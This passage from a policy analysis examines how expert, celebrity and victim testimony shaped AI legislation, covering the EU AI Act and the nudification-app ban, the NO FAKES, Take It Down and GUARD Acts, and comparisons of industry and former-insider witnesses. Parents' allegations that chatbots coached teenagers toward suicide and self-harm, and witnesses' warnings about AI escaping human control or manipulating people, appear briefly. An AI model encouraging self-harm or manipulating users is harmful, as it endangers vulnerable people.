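The Act largely kept the other two exclusions. It still exempts much research and development, as well as most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The same witness raised all three points at the same hearing, but only the one that ChatGPT had made urgent led to a major change. This is a single comparison, and some exclusions would be harder to remove than others, but it suggests that outside events mattered more than the testimony. The hearing may still have helped by preparing MEPs to act quickly once the technology was in the news.

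Witnesses' influence is harder to trace from mid-2023, when the Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiating in trilogues, closed meetings at which they work out a common text. That autumn France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose AI models. The deal of December 2023 kept binding rules and reserved the strictest ones for the most powerful models. The public can compare the opening positions with the final text, but no transcript shows which arguments persuaded negotiators or whether anyone mentioned a witness.

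### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. The Commission's omnibus proposal did not include a ban on them. Then, around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, causing an international outcry.

Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reports that the committees' two rapporteurs for the AI part of the omnibus, announced on 19 January, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. By 18 March the ban was in the text that their committees approved by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The same text delayed the Act's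 rules for high-risk systems, so the vote does not measure support for the ban alone.

No witness stands out as the source of the measure. Commission officials spoke at the sessions in December and January, and the scandal over Grok gave MEPs an obvious reason to act even without a hearing. In the United States, by contrast, named victims campaigned for the laws on intimate deepfakes. European victims may have contacted MEPs privately, but lists of speakers would not show that.

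Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a deal early on 7 May, and the committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's first proposal to entry into force. Expert testimony can change little in a narrow ban that few people oppose.

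### What the Parliament publishes

The Parliament publishes a good deal of material on many hearings. The page for the European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021) has the programme, meeting documents, a recording and background reading. The reading list includes a BSA study and three publications by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the heads of both organisations spoke at the hearing. Access Now also spoke, but the list includes nothing by it. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'* (2021), issued by the special committee after the farming hearing, summarises the main points and includes contributions.

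These documents show who spoke, but not who proposed them or which names the groups rejected. The minutes of the coordinators' meetings are the most likely place to find this information. *A Patchwork of Opacities*, an analysis by the non-profit network Civil Society Europe, examined the websites of 24 committees and subcommittees in 2024. Only six published these minutes as separate documents. Ten attached them to other minutes, and six, including the civil liberties committee, gave only a summary of the coordinators' decisions. Ten committees did not even list their coordinators, which favours lobbyists who already know who they are.

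Half of the 24 committees published both the order of voting and the compromise amendments, which political groups agree on to replace their separate proposals. Without these documents, an outsider watching a committee vote on AI rules cannot tell what is passing. Civil Society Europe found that just one committee published the trilogue tables comparing the institutions' positions, although it identifies that committee as the industry committee in one passage and the internal market committee in another.

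The Parliament's secretariat replied that committees already publish more than the rules require, and that differences in their work and resources make uniform practice impossible. It said committees have no duty to publish trilogue papers on their own initiative but regularly report on the talks at public meetings. In March 2024 the Parliament began to require compromise amendments to appear 24 hours before a vote. Civil Society Europe accepts that this should help, but notes that the EU's General Court has called trilogues "a decisive stage in the legislative process" and that the Parliament must in principle release the papers on request. Anyone tracing an AI provision may learn more by requesting these papers during the talks than by watching recorded hearings.

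### Disputes over who gets invited

Some of the complaints concern committee chairs. In March 2025 the constitutional affairs committee invited Alberto Alemanno, a law professor, to speak on electoral reform, and told him that the groups' coordinators had endorsed his name. Hours later the committee's staff wrote that they had only been checking his availability and would send a formal invitation if the committee selected him. The Good Lobby (2025) reports the exchange and complains that the chair, Sven Simon of the EPP, apparently overrode the coordinators. Alemanno founded The Good Lobby, so this is one side's account. The staff's explanation is possible, but hard to reconcile with an invitation that mentioned an endorsement.

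The same article reports that Laurent Pech, an expert on the rule of law, withdrew from a symposium because the committee had invited people whom Pech considered complicit in breaches of the rule of law. A committee that must satisfy several political groups will sometimes invite people whom other experts find unacceptable. Simon's committee also deals with AI. It was one of three that organised the hearing described in the European Parliament's *Democracy and Elections in the AI Era* (2026), which took place on the day of the omnibus vote.

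A panel balanced between groups can still favour some interests over others. In September 2026 two committees held a hearing on another omnibus, which would rewrite about ten laws on food and animal feed. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe complained beforehand that the panel lacked independent experts on human toxicology. Tilly Metz, a Green MEP, said afterwards that most speakers had represented industry and chemical-intensive farming, according to The Good Lobby (2026). Metz counted one independent scientist who actively publishes on the ecological effects of pesticides, Martina Vijver of Leiden University, and no expert on human health.

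Vijver criticised the proposal to allow pesticide approvals with no end date and suggested alternatives, so the panel did include some criticism. But MEPs had already tabled nearly 1,500 amendments, and the panel had no health expert to tell them which ones mattered for human health.

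## Do celebrities, victims and bereaved parents change AI bills?

Congressional committees have made singers and grieving parents some of the most prominent witnesses at their hearings on AI, though these witnesses can rarely explain what an amendment would do.

Members of Congress usually invite celebrities to testify because they attract publicity, as the journalist Cokie Roberts told listeners of Spokane Public Radio (2019). NOTUS's *Want to Make Something Happen in Congress* describes an example from outside AI, in which the House Small Business Committee heard from Angie Katsanevas, a star of *The Real Housewives of Salt Lake City*, about franchising. The chair had never watched the show, but his staff had suggested her. Reporters and cameras lined up for the hearing, though his hearings don't usually draw a crowd.

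Victims and parents attract media coverage, as celebrities do, but they also offer evidence that a harm is real. A company can dismiss a predicted harm as speculation much more easily than it can dismiss a witness's account of what happened to a child. Few senators want to be seen attacking such a witness. Still, one family's experience can't show how common a harm is or which rule would have prevented it.

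### What research has found about celebrity witnesses

At least 400 celebrities have testified in Congress since 1969, according to Darr and Strine's *A Pentadic Analysis of Celebrity Testimony in Congressional Hearings*. They define a celebrity as anyone in a visible part of the entertainment industry, including athletes and authors. Even several times 400 would be well under 1% of the witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data.

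Darr and Strine read 72 celebrities' opening statements and found that most played down their fame. The speakers presented themselves as speaking for people who had no voice, and relied on personal stories and emotional appeals. Christopher Reeve appeared five times in the sample and never mentioned his acting career.

Celebrity witnesses attract attention less reliably than committees seem to assume. In 2014 the comedian Seth Rogen told a Senate subcommittee about a relative with Alzheimer's disease, then complained on Twitter that only two senators had come. Atkinson and DeWitt (2017), in *Snubbing Seth Rogen*, examined 20 years of hearings and found that the typical celebrity witness did not raise members' attendance.

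Findings on press coverage conflict. A dissertation by Harvey found that celebrities who take up a public issue produce larger spikes in media attention than politicians do. Strine, in *Stars on Capitol Hill*, found no significant difference in *New York Times* coverage between committees that hosted celebrities and committees that didn't from 1973 to 1999. Both could be right, because Harvey's result covers advocacy of every kind, much of it outside hearings. Strine also found that chairs with unusually extreme views were more likely to invite celebrities, perhaps because they needed more outside support.

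A celebrity's testimony can have an audience even when the hearing room is empty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seth Rogen congressional testimony* pointed out that a celebrity's real audience inside Congress is committee staff, who write the bills and brief members on how to vote.

It is much less clear whether any of this helps a bill pass. From 1997 to 2018, House committees that gave more of their hearings to high-profile witnesses tended to be more effective at legislating. But an active committee with a popular bill has more reason to invite such witnesses, so its success may have led to the invitations. Speaking at a congressional hearing also doesn't seem to make a statement much more persuasive. In survey experiments, telling people that someone had made a statement in congressional testimony rarely changed what they believed.

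### Performers and the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. Four senators from both parties published a draft on 12 October 2023 (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill*, 2023). A summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office cited a song with fake vocals by Drake and The Weeknd and a dental advertisement with a fake Tom Hanks as examples of the problem. Famous people's experiences had therefore influenced the bill before any performer testified about the draft.

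Coons chaired a hearing on the draft on 30 April 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The NO FAKES Act* (2024) lists six witnesses:

- Tahliah Barnett, the British singer and dancer known as FKA twigs
- Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group
- Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union
- Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios
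- Graham Davies of the Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming services
- Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego

Industry had half the witness seats at the 2024 Senate hearing where the singer FKA twigs testified about a draft bill. Unlike most of the celebrities Darr and Strine studied, she began with a long list of professional achievements. She then claimed to speak for all creators and warned that a child might one day lose control of their own voice. In her *Statement for US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property* (2024), she asked for control and consent but didn't mention any provision of the draft. She didn't object to the technology itself and had made a deepfake of herself to handle her social media.

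Under questioning, she argued more specifically that her voice and likeness could not belong to anyone else, and said she wanted her family to protect her legacy after her death, according to *Senate Holds Hearing on Ways to Improve Draft Digital Replica Bill* (Rothman, 2024). Rothman, a law professor who had testified at a related House hearing, also recorded the other witnesses' positions. The senators introduced a revised bill on 31 July 2024, so the draft and the revised bill can be compared with the testimony given between them.

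| Issue | Draft of October 2023 | Witnesses in April 2024 | Bill of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control during life | Licences of any length or scope | Only Kyncl wanted the right to be transferable; Crabtree-Ireland suggested a seven-year limit on licences, Ramsey licences for specific performances | No transfer; licences of up to ten years, with a description of the uses |
| Liability | Strict, as Senator Thom Tillis described it | Davies wanted protection for platforms; most thought removal on request might be reasonable | Only for those who know the replica is unauthorised; platforms escape liability if they remove it on notice |
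| Rights after death | 70 years | From none (Sheffner) to perpetual (Crabtree-Ireland) | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if the replica is in commercial use |

The bill moved towards what most of the panel wanted on the first two issues. If FKA twigs influenced any provision, it was probably the change on licensing, although Ramsey and Crabtree-Ireland had made the same case in more detail. The experts are more likely to have influenced the bill on liability. Tillis asked the witnesses in writing whether a strict-liability bill needed a procedure for removing replicas on notice. In *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey*, Ramsey (2024) advised against strict liability for companies. In *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, Sheffner (2024) said the film studios wanted rights holders to have an effective remedy.

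But the witnesses did not get everything they agreed on. All who addressed the question wanted the federal law to override conflicting state laws. The July bill does little to override them and leaves in place any state law passed before 2025, which Rothman's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* (2024) calls disappointing. Rothman also points out that an "authorized representative" could sign a licence without the performer seeing it. Performers with a bad manager could therefore lose control of their replicas for ten years, which is close to what FKA twigs had asked Congress to prevent.

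Negotiation over the drafts is also a more direct explanation for the changes. Hughes, in *NO FAKES Act*, reports that Judiciary Committee staff worked through many drafts with the record companies' association (the RIAA), SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association, and that AI companies also took part. SAG-AFTRA and the studios each had a witness at the hearing, and Warner belongs to the RIAA. FKA twigs testified on one afternoon, but these organisations could negotiate over wording for months. The bill also included a broad shield from liability for general AI products that happen to be capable of making replicas, a provision that troubled Hughes and that no performer had asked for.

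#### Martina McBride in 2025

The country singer Martina McBride testified in support of the bill on 21 May 2025, at a hearing chaired by Blackburn, one of its authors. RIAA's *Country Music Icon Martina McBride Appears Before Senate* (2025) lists the other witnesses as Mitch Glazier of the RIAA, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, Suzana Carlos of YouTube and Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The sponsors had already reintroduced the bill that spring (Recording Academy, 2025), so McBride was supporting an existing text.

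The next version, a year later, made two notable additions. It let people formally contest a platform's removal of their posts, and it exempted non-profit libraries, archives and universities. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) traces the right to contest removals to criticism from open-internet groups. Both additions protect people who use or share replicas, so neither looks like a response to McBride.

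The hearing may have had more effect on a different bill. The House was then proposing to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. At the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press (2025), Blackburn objected that this would override Tennessee's law against cloning artists' voices before Congress had passed anything to replace it. Six weeks later Blackburn led the amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate passed 99 to 1. Musicians' interests clearly mattered to a senator from Tennessee, but they would have mattered without McBride's testimony, and many state officials had also been fighting the moratorium.

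The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) records that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns. LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) shows no later step. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

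Performers have also lobbied outside hearings. Earlier in 2026, Grammy-winning and Grammy-nominated artists joined music-industry leaders in meetings with 40 members of Congress, including some on the Judiciary Committee, according to the Recording Academy (2026).

### Teenage victims and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and other girls into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get the images removed, and succeeded only after the office of Texas senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Francesca Mani, also 14, was among the girls targeted in a similar way at a New Jersey high school.

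Mani's family was the first of the two to testify. In March 2024 Mani's mother, Dorota, addressed the same House Oversight subcommittee that had questioned Hammond and Chowdhury three months earlier. The other three witnesses came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the technology trade association NetChoice and the law school of the University of California, Irvine.

Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024, and both girls attended the announcement. Berry and her mother testified eight days later, at a hearing that Cruz held in Dallas. They asked Congress to punish people who share such images and to make platforms remove them quickly. The bill already made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The final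 law kept the 48-hour deadline.

The testimony in Dallas therefore can't have produced the main provisions. Berry's experience very probably influenced them, since the removal rule deals with exactly the problem the family had with Snapchat. But Cruz learned of it because a constituent asked for help. Dorota Mani spoke before the bill existed, although to a committee in the other chamber.

The girls' stories may have been necessary, but they were not enough to get the bill through the House until it had powerful supporters. The Senate passed it without opposition in December 2024, but it died in the House. Cruz reintroduced it on 16 January 2025, and the Senate passed it again on 13 February. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The stories were the same in both years, but in the meantime Republicans had gained control of the Senate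 and the presidency, Cruz had become chair of the Commerce Committee, and Melania Trump had taken up the bill as a personal cause.

### Bereaved parents and the GUARD Act

Three of the five witnesses at Hawley's chatbot hearing of 16 September 2025 were parents. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son and Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died by suicide. The families allege that chatbots made by Character.AI and OpenAI coached the boys, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The third parent testified as Jane Doe. Her son had harmed himself and survived. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. The parents wanted Congress to hold the companies responsible and require better protection for children.

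Six weeks later, on 28 October, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with parents at his side. The bill would ban AI companions, chatbots built to act as a friend or partner, for anyone under 18. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and companies could face criminal penalties (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025).

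Hawley's bill is the only one of the three that was introduced after its best-known hearing, so the hearing could have influenced it, but the ideas were older. Common Sense Media had recommended in April 2025 that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots, and the American Psychological Association had been urging federal regulators to act against chatbots that pose as therapists. California enacted a disclosure rule for companion chatbots two weeks before Hawley introduced his bill. Hawley had also begun investigating Meta's chatbots in August. Most likely, the parents made the subject urgent, and the two advocacy groups and the states supplied most of the remedies.

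By December, seven more senators, three Republicans and four Democrats, had cosponsored the bill (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026 while parents watched. Student reporters at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, wrote that Hawley read out families' accounts before the vote and called the bill the Senate's response to such cases.

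From the start, the GUARD Act included a criminal offence for soliciting minors to harm themselves. Hawley's October announcement mentions criminal penalties only for sexual content, while Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) also lists the self-harm offence. Someone comparing the two press releases might therefore wrongly conclude that the parents had won a new provision.

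The provisions also apply differently to the parents' cases. According to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* (2026), the ban for minors applies to companion chatbots, while the rule against encouraging self-harm applies to all chatbots. The ban plainly targets the kind of product Garcia's son used, which was built around simulated characters. Raine's son used ChatGPT, a general assistant. For a child like him, the self-harm rule would probably matter more than the ban, which got most of the headlines.

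Other senators drew different conclusions from the same kind of case. In June 2026 John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a framework covering safety, privacy and parents' powers (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, late July 2026). A parent's testimony can persuade a senator to act without settling whether to ban a product or let parents supervise it.

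### Do stories explain which bills moved?

These cases suggest that vivid stories move narrow bills faster than expert warnings move broad ones. The Take It Down Act became law eleven months after Cruz first introduced it, and the GUARD Act took six months to win a unanimous committee vote. Some of the world's best-known AI researchers testified at Blumenthal's hearings in 2023, but Congress still has no law on frontier AI. In a story about a fake nude image, there is a victim, an offender and an act to prohibit. Legislators have none of these when experts warn that future systems might escape human control, so they have to design a whole system of tests or licences.

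Both the witness and the bill differ in this comparison, so other cases help to separate their effects. Bereaved parents also campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, a much broader bill about social media. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. In the EU, a narrow ban on nudification apps passed within months, and no victim stands out among the witnesses. The breadth of a bill seems to matter more than who testifies, but a few cases chosen because they are well known can't settle the question.

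Cost to industry explains some of the pattern. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the Take It Down Act, and large platforms already had systems for removing images on request. But the NO FAKES Act has moved slowly even though technology companies, including YouTube, also supported it. The GUARD Act, which would bar a whole age group from some products, cleared its committee despite what Hawley described to Fox News as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". This is the best evidence that parents' stories can overcome corporate opposition, at least in committee, though senators risk little by voting to send a bill to the floor if they expect it to stop there.

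Companies can also accept a bill but try to change its definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. A grieving parent is unlikely to notice that a definition leaves out the product their child used, and a committee with no technical witness may also miss it.

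All three bills had sponsors from both parties, so bipartisan support can't explain why only one became law. Bipartisan support is also hard to separate from the influence of witnesses, because a sympathetic witness may bring the two parties together. Hawley and Blumenthal agree on little outside technology, but neither takes a political risk by appearing with Megan Garcia.

Personal testimony looks more powerful than it is because stories that did not lead to legislation are harder to find. Such failures are not publicized, and there is no list of American victims who testified on AI and never saw a bill. In Britain, musicians and authors had fame, sympathy and large majorities in the House of Lords, but still failed to get their transparency duty past a government that opposed it.

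When all the witnesses on a panel agree, lawmakers can also move quickly without hearing objections. Civil-liberties and privacy groups have criticised the GUARD Act's wording as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against moral panic and argues that many such bills copy measures that had already failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose works for a think tank that technology companies help to fund, but whether age checks work is a fair question, and the September 2025 hearing had no witness to press it.

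## Do different kinds of witness raise different risks?

Not having a witness who could question age checks matters only if nobody else on the panel was likely to question them. The choice of witnesses would hardly matter if executives, academics, officials and parents all told a committee the same things about AI. Researchers have measured how technical the language of witnesses is in hearings on all subjects, and have looked for recurring ideas in a few AI hearings. The official records also let readers directly compare what company executives and former insiders told the same subcommittee.

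### Counting analytical words

Ban and colleagues checked whether officials and researchers provide more analytical information, meaning testable claims about policy, than other witnesses. They used transcripts of House hearings from the 105th to the 114th Congress (1997 to the start of 2017).

The team drew up a list of 134 keywords, mostly word stems, so that "estim" matches both "estimate" and "estimated". Many came from committee members' statements that Park had identified in earlier work as seeking information rather than grandstanding. Others came from the sections of a Harvard dictionary on knowledge, causes, comparisons and quantities, and the team added similar words by hand. It then calculated the share of each witness's words that were on the list, and compared types of witness while controlling for the subject, the committee, the Congress and several features of the hearing.

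Federal officials and researchers used the most keywords as a share of the words they spoke, and ordinary citizens and religious organisations used the fewest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points. In testimony of average length, about 1,923 words, an official would use about 32 more keywords than a citizen.

Witness type is still a poor predictor of what any single testimony will contain. Together with all the controls, it explained only about 15% of the variation in keyword shares. Whether the hearing was on a bill made almost no difference, about one extra keyword per testimony. If committees hear less analysis when they are considering a bill, it is probably because they invite different people, since witnesses of a given type use much the same language at both kinds of hearing.

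To test the measure, two research assistants read pairs of paragraphs and picked the more analytical one in each. The correlation between their judgements and the keyword shares was 0.6, which is respectable but leaves a lot of disagreement. The 100 paragraphs were spread evenly from very few keywords to very many, which probably makes the agreement higher than it would be for ordinary testimony.

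The published examples show how the count can go wrong. One of the highest-scoring statements was "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs", a request for clarification. One of the lowest-scoring included a checkable forecast that more money would be going out than coming in by 2017. A keyword count also ignores whether a statement is true and which risk it is about. The problem would be worse at AI hearings because "risk" and "technolog" are both on the list, so a vague promise to manage the risks of the technology would score well. A mother reading out the messages a chatbot sent her son would probably score badly, although her evidence is specific and easy to verify.

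Ban and colleagues also studied what witnesses talked about at House hearings on health. They used a topic model, which is software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Officials spoke mainly about medical practice and about running and monitoring government programmes, while researchers devoted a larger share of their statements to research than any other group did. This is better evidence that the choice of witnesses affects what a committee hears. But the hearings ranged from flu vaccines to veterans' hospitals, so some of the difference may arise because committees invited different kinds of witness to hearings on different subjects.

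### Three themes in Blumenthal's hearings

Leach studied ideas instead of vocabulary, sorting passages of testimony from Blumenthal's six hearings into themes. Leach looked for shared beliefs about AI, especially those based on older ideas of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest. The article identifies three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the nation's interest and in competition with China. According to Leach, industry witnesses expressed these beliefs, senators adopted them, and strict regulation came to look costly or futile.

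The article gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each kind of witness expressed each belief, so its argument depends heavily on the examples. Readers can check who spoke first in the official records.

Leach's best example of a senator repeating a witness's claim comes from Blumenthal. Altman told the subcommittee in May 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of the May hearing, shows that Blumenthal had already mentioned cancer and climate in his opening remarks, before Altman spoke. Leach also quotes Senator Dick Durbin calling AI's potential "enormous", but Durbin said this before the testimony too, and the quotation leaves out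 his next sentence, in which he called the danger profound as well.

The order is also wrong in the main example of inevitability. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who told senators in September that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who had used the same metaphor in May.

The theme of national competition fits the argument somewhat better. Altman said in his opening statement that American leadership was critical if AI was to reflect democratic values, and Senator Chris Coons later asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies against the Chinese system. But Hawley had mentioned China before any witness spoke. Leach also assigns to the first hearing a remark by Dally about preserving the American lead, although Dally did not testify until the third.

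Industry could still have influenced the senators. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately with senators, so the ideas could have reached them before the hearing. The ideas could also have come from the news, or from an enthusiasm for technology that many senators had long before ChatGPT. Similar wording doesn't show who persuaded whom, and if the senators already held these beliefs, a different witness list might not have changed their minds much.

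Academics expressed some of the same beliefs. Stuart Russell of Berkeley testified with Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei on 25 July 2023, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). He put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach treats this as a sign of how widely the industry's optimism had spread, but it could equally be Russell's own view. He had also signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, so believing in huge benefits doesn't commit a witness to light regulation. Russell described the money as a "huge magnet", and such a strong incentive is a reason to expect companies to cut corners.

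Leach also makes some industry statements look more hostile to regulation than they were. The article quotes Altman's wish to protect small companies and open-source projects as an example of linking American values to unrestricted development. In the hearing record, Altman was answering Senator Jon Ossoff's question about what a law should cover, and he immediately went on to suggest that the most capable systems should need a licence. It is reasonable to suspect that licences would benefit OpenAI by making it harder for new companies to compete, but that is a different criticism from saying that Altman opposed regulation.

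The senators did not accept every industry theme, either. In September 2024 Hawley said that many witnesses had used competition with China to argue that Congress should do little or nothing, and asked Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, why that was wrong. Toner called the argument "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and American controls on chip exports. Hawley's question supports Leach's view that the argument was common, but also shows that he wanted a witness to rebut it.

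### Executives and former insiders

The table uses Tech Policy Press transcripts to compare the spoken opening statements of the two executives at the May 2023 hearing with those of the four witnesses in September 2024. Of the four, William Saunders had worked at OpenAI, David Evan Harris at Meta and Margaret Mitchell at Google. Opening statements are the fairest basis for comparison because witnesses chose their content, whereas later answers depend on what senators asked.

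| Subject | Altman and Montgomery, May 2023 | Toner, Saunders, Harris and Mitchell, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "Serious risks", not described (Altman) | Human extinction (Toner); cyberattacks and biological weapons (Saunders) |
| Jobs | Better jobs in future (Altman) | Radical changes to employment (Saunders) |
| Bias | Montgomery | Harris, Mitchell |
| Elections | Neither | Harris |
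| Companies hiding or neglecting risks | Neither | All four |
| Remedies | Licences and tests for powerful models, global coordination (Altman); rules for risky uses, impact assessments, telling users they are dealing with AI (Montgomery) | Some form of transparency or disclosure (all four); whistleblower protection (Toner, Saunders, Mitchell); outside audits or tests (Toner, Saunders); liability (Toner, Harris); research funding (Toner, Mitchell) |

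The two groups differed most over the companies' conduct. Altman and Montgomery both described safeguards their companies had adopted, and neither suggested that a company might conceal a problem. All four later witnesses said that commercial pressure led companies to neglect safety. Three of them also wanted protection for whistleblowers, which would have little purpose if companies had nothing to hide.

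Their accounts of GPT-4 show what a committee can miss by hearing only from the company. Altman said that OpenAI had tested the model for more than six months before release. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen the model. Toner, under questioning, described press reports that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. All three statements could be true. When Hawley read out Altman's description of the testing, Toner replied that it could be accurate, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided.

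The two hearings were sixteen months apart, so events in between, such as the resignations from OpenAI's safety team, could explain some of the difference. Gary Marcus's testimony helps separate the effect of time from the effect of employment, because he testified alongside Altman and Montgomery but spoke mainly as an academic. His opening statement warned of interference in elections, manipulated markets, dangerous medical advice and a chatbot that may have played a part in a suicide. He also accused companies of irresponsibility and wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. The executives could have raised all of this that day but did not. Marcus had founded AI companies himself, so his independence from OpenAI and IBM probably mattered more than a lack of ties to the industry.

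Marcus also drew an answer from Altman that a panel of executives alone might never have produced. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal was still quoting that answer when he opened the September 2024 hearing.

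When a witness leaves a risk out of an opening statement, the omission matters less if members already know to ask about it. Altman didn't mention elections in his opening statement, but when Hawley asked about them, he called the power of AI models to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns. He also agreed with Blumenthal that independent audits were very important, which is close to what Toner and Saunders later proposed. It is much harder for members to ask about a security flaw that only employees know about.

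The choice of former insiders was not neutral. Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for AI legislation a year earlier, and Saunders and Harris both praised it in their opening statements. The subcommittee heard from people who had left large companies and wanted stricter rules, but not from any former employee who thought OpenAI had been careful enough. Testimony from six people at two hearings on different themes can show that executives leave things out, but not how often former employees in general would disagree with the executives.

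A more systematic test would apply one list of risks to a large number of testimonies. *Regulating AI* (2026) does something similar for reports by committees in US state legislatures, comparing the risks they discuss with those in research on human–computer interaction. Overreliance on AI in decisions came up in 27% of the reports and 32% of the relevant research. The risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research and in none of the reports. Because the study coded reports and not testimony, it can't show whether the committees invited nobody who would raise that risk or heard about it and left it out.

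### Disagreements within the industry

Counting industry witnesses as a single group can hide disagreements among them. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked all three witnesses whether the United States needed an agency to oversee AI. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said "I don't think so", because IBM wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI. Later, Booker asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a nimble specialist agency, and she replied, "Oh, absolutely." Someone coding the transcript could record IBM as supporting or opposing a new agency, depending on which answer they used.

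The industry witnesses split again that September, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Dally dismissed uncontrollable human-level AI as "science fiction, not reality" and argued that laws already covered many uses. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, an independent agency, and emergency brakes on AI that controls infrastructure such as the electricity grid. Dally did accept that high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, and the two disagreed mainly over whether the most powerful models needed special rules regardless of how they were used.

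Industry witnesses also contradicted each other on a question of fact. In May, Altman argued that the United States could lead on international standards because training large models depended on a small supply of suitable chips and on companies the country had power over. In September, Dally said that no nation and no company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. Senators needed to know which of them was right before deciding whether controls on chips could work. Both witnesses' companies had a commercial interest in the answer, but the interest of Dally's company, Nvidia, was more direct because it sells the chips.

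Former insiders disagreed too, though more about priorities than remedies. Toner and Saunders focused on AI that might match or surpass people, which Saunders thought could arrive in as little as three years. Harris talked mostly about elections and deepfakes, and Mitchell about biased data and the use of people's work without consent or payment. Saunders acknowledged the differences but expected the four to find common ground.

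A chair can therefore choose industry witnesses for their message, just as with researchers. Blumenthal invited both Smith, who argued for licensing powerful models, and Dally, who said fears of losing control of them were unfounded, but a chair could have chosen an industry-only panel to present just one of those views.

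## How can anyone tell whether testimony changed a bill?

Brad Smith told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he supported licences for powerful AI models. If Congress ever requires them, the law will match his testimony, but the senators may have settled on licences before they invited him.

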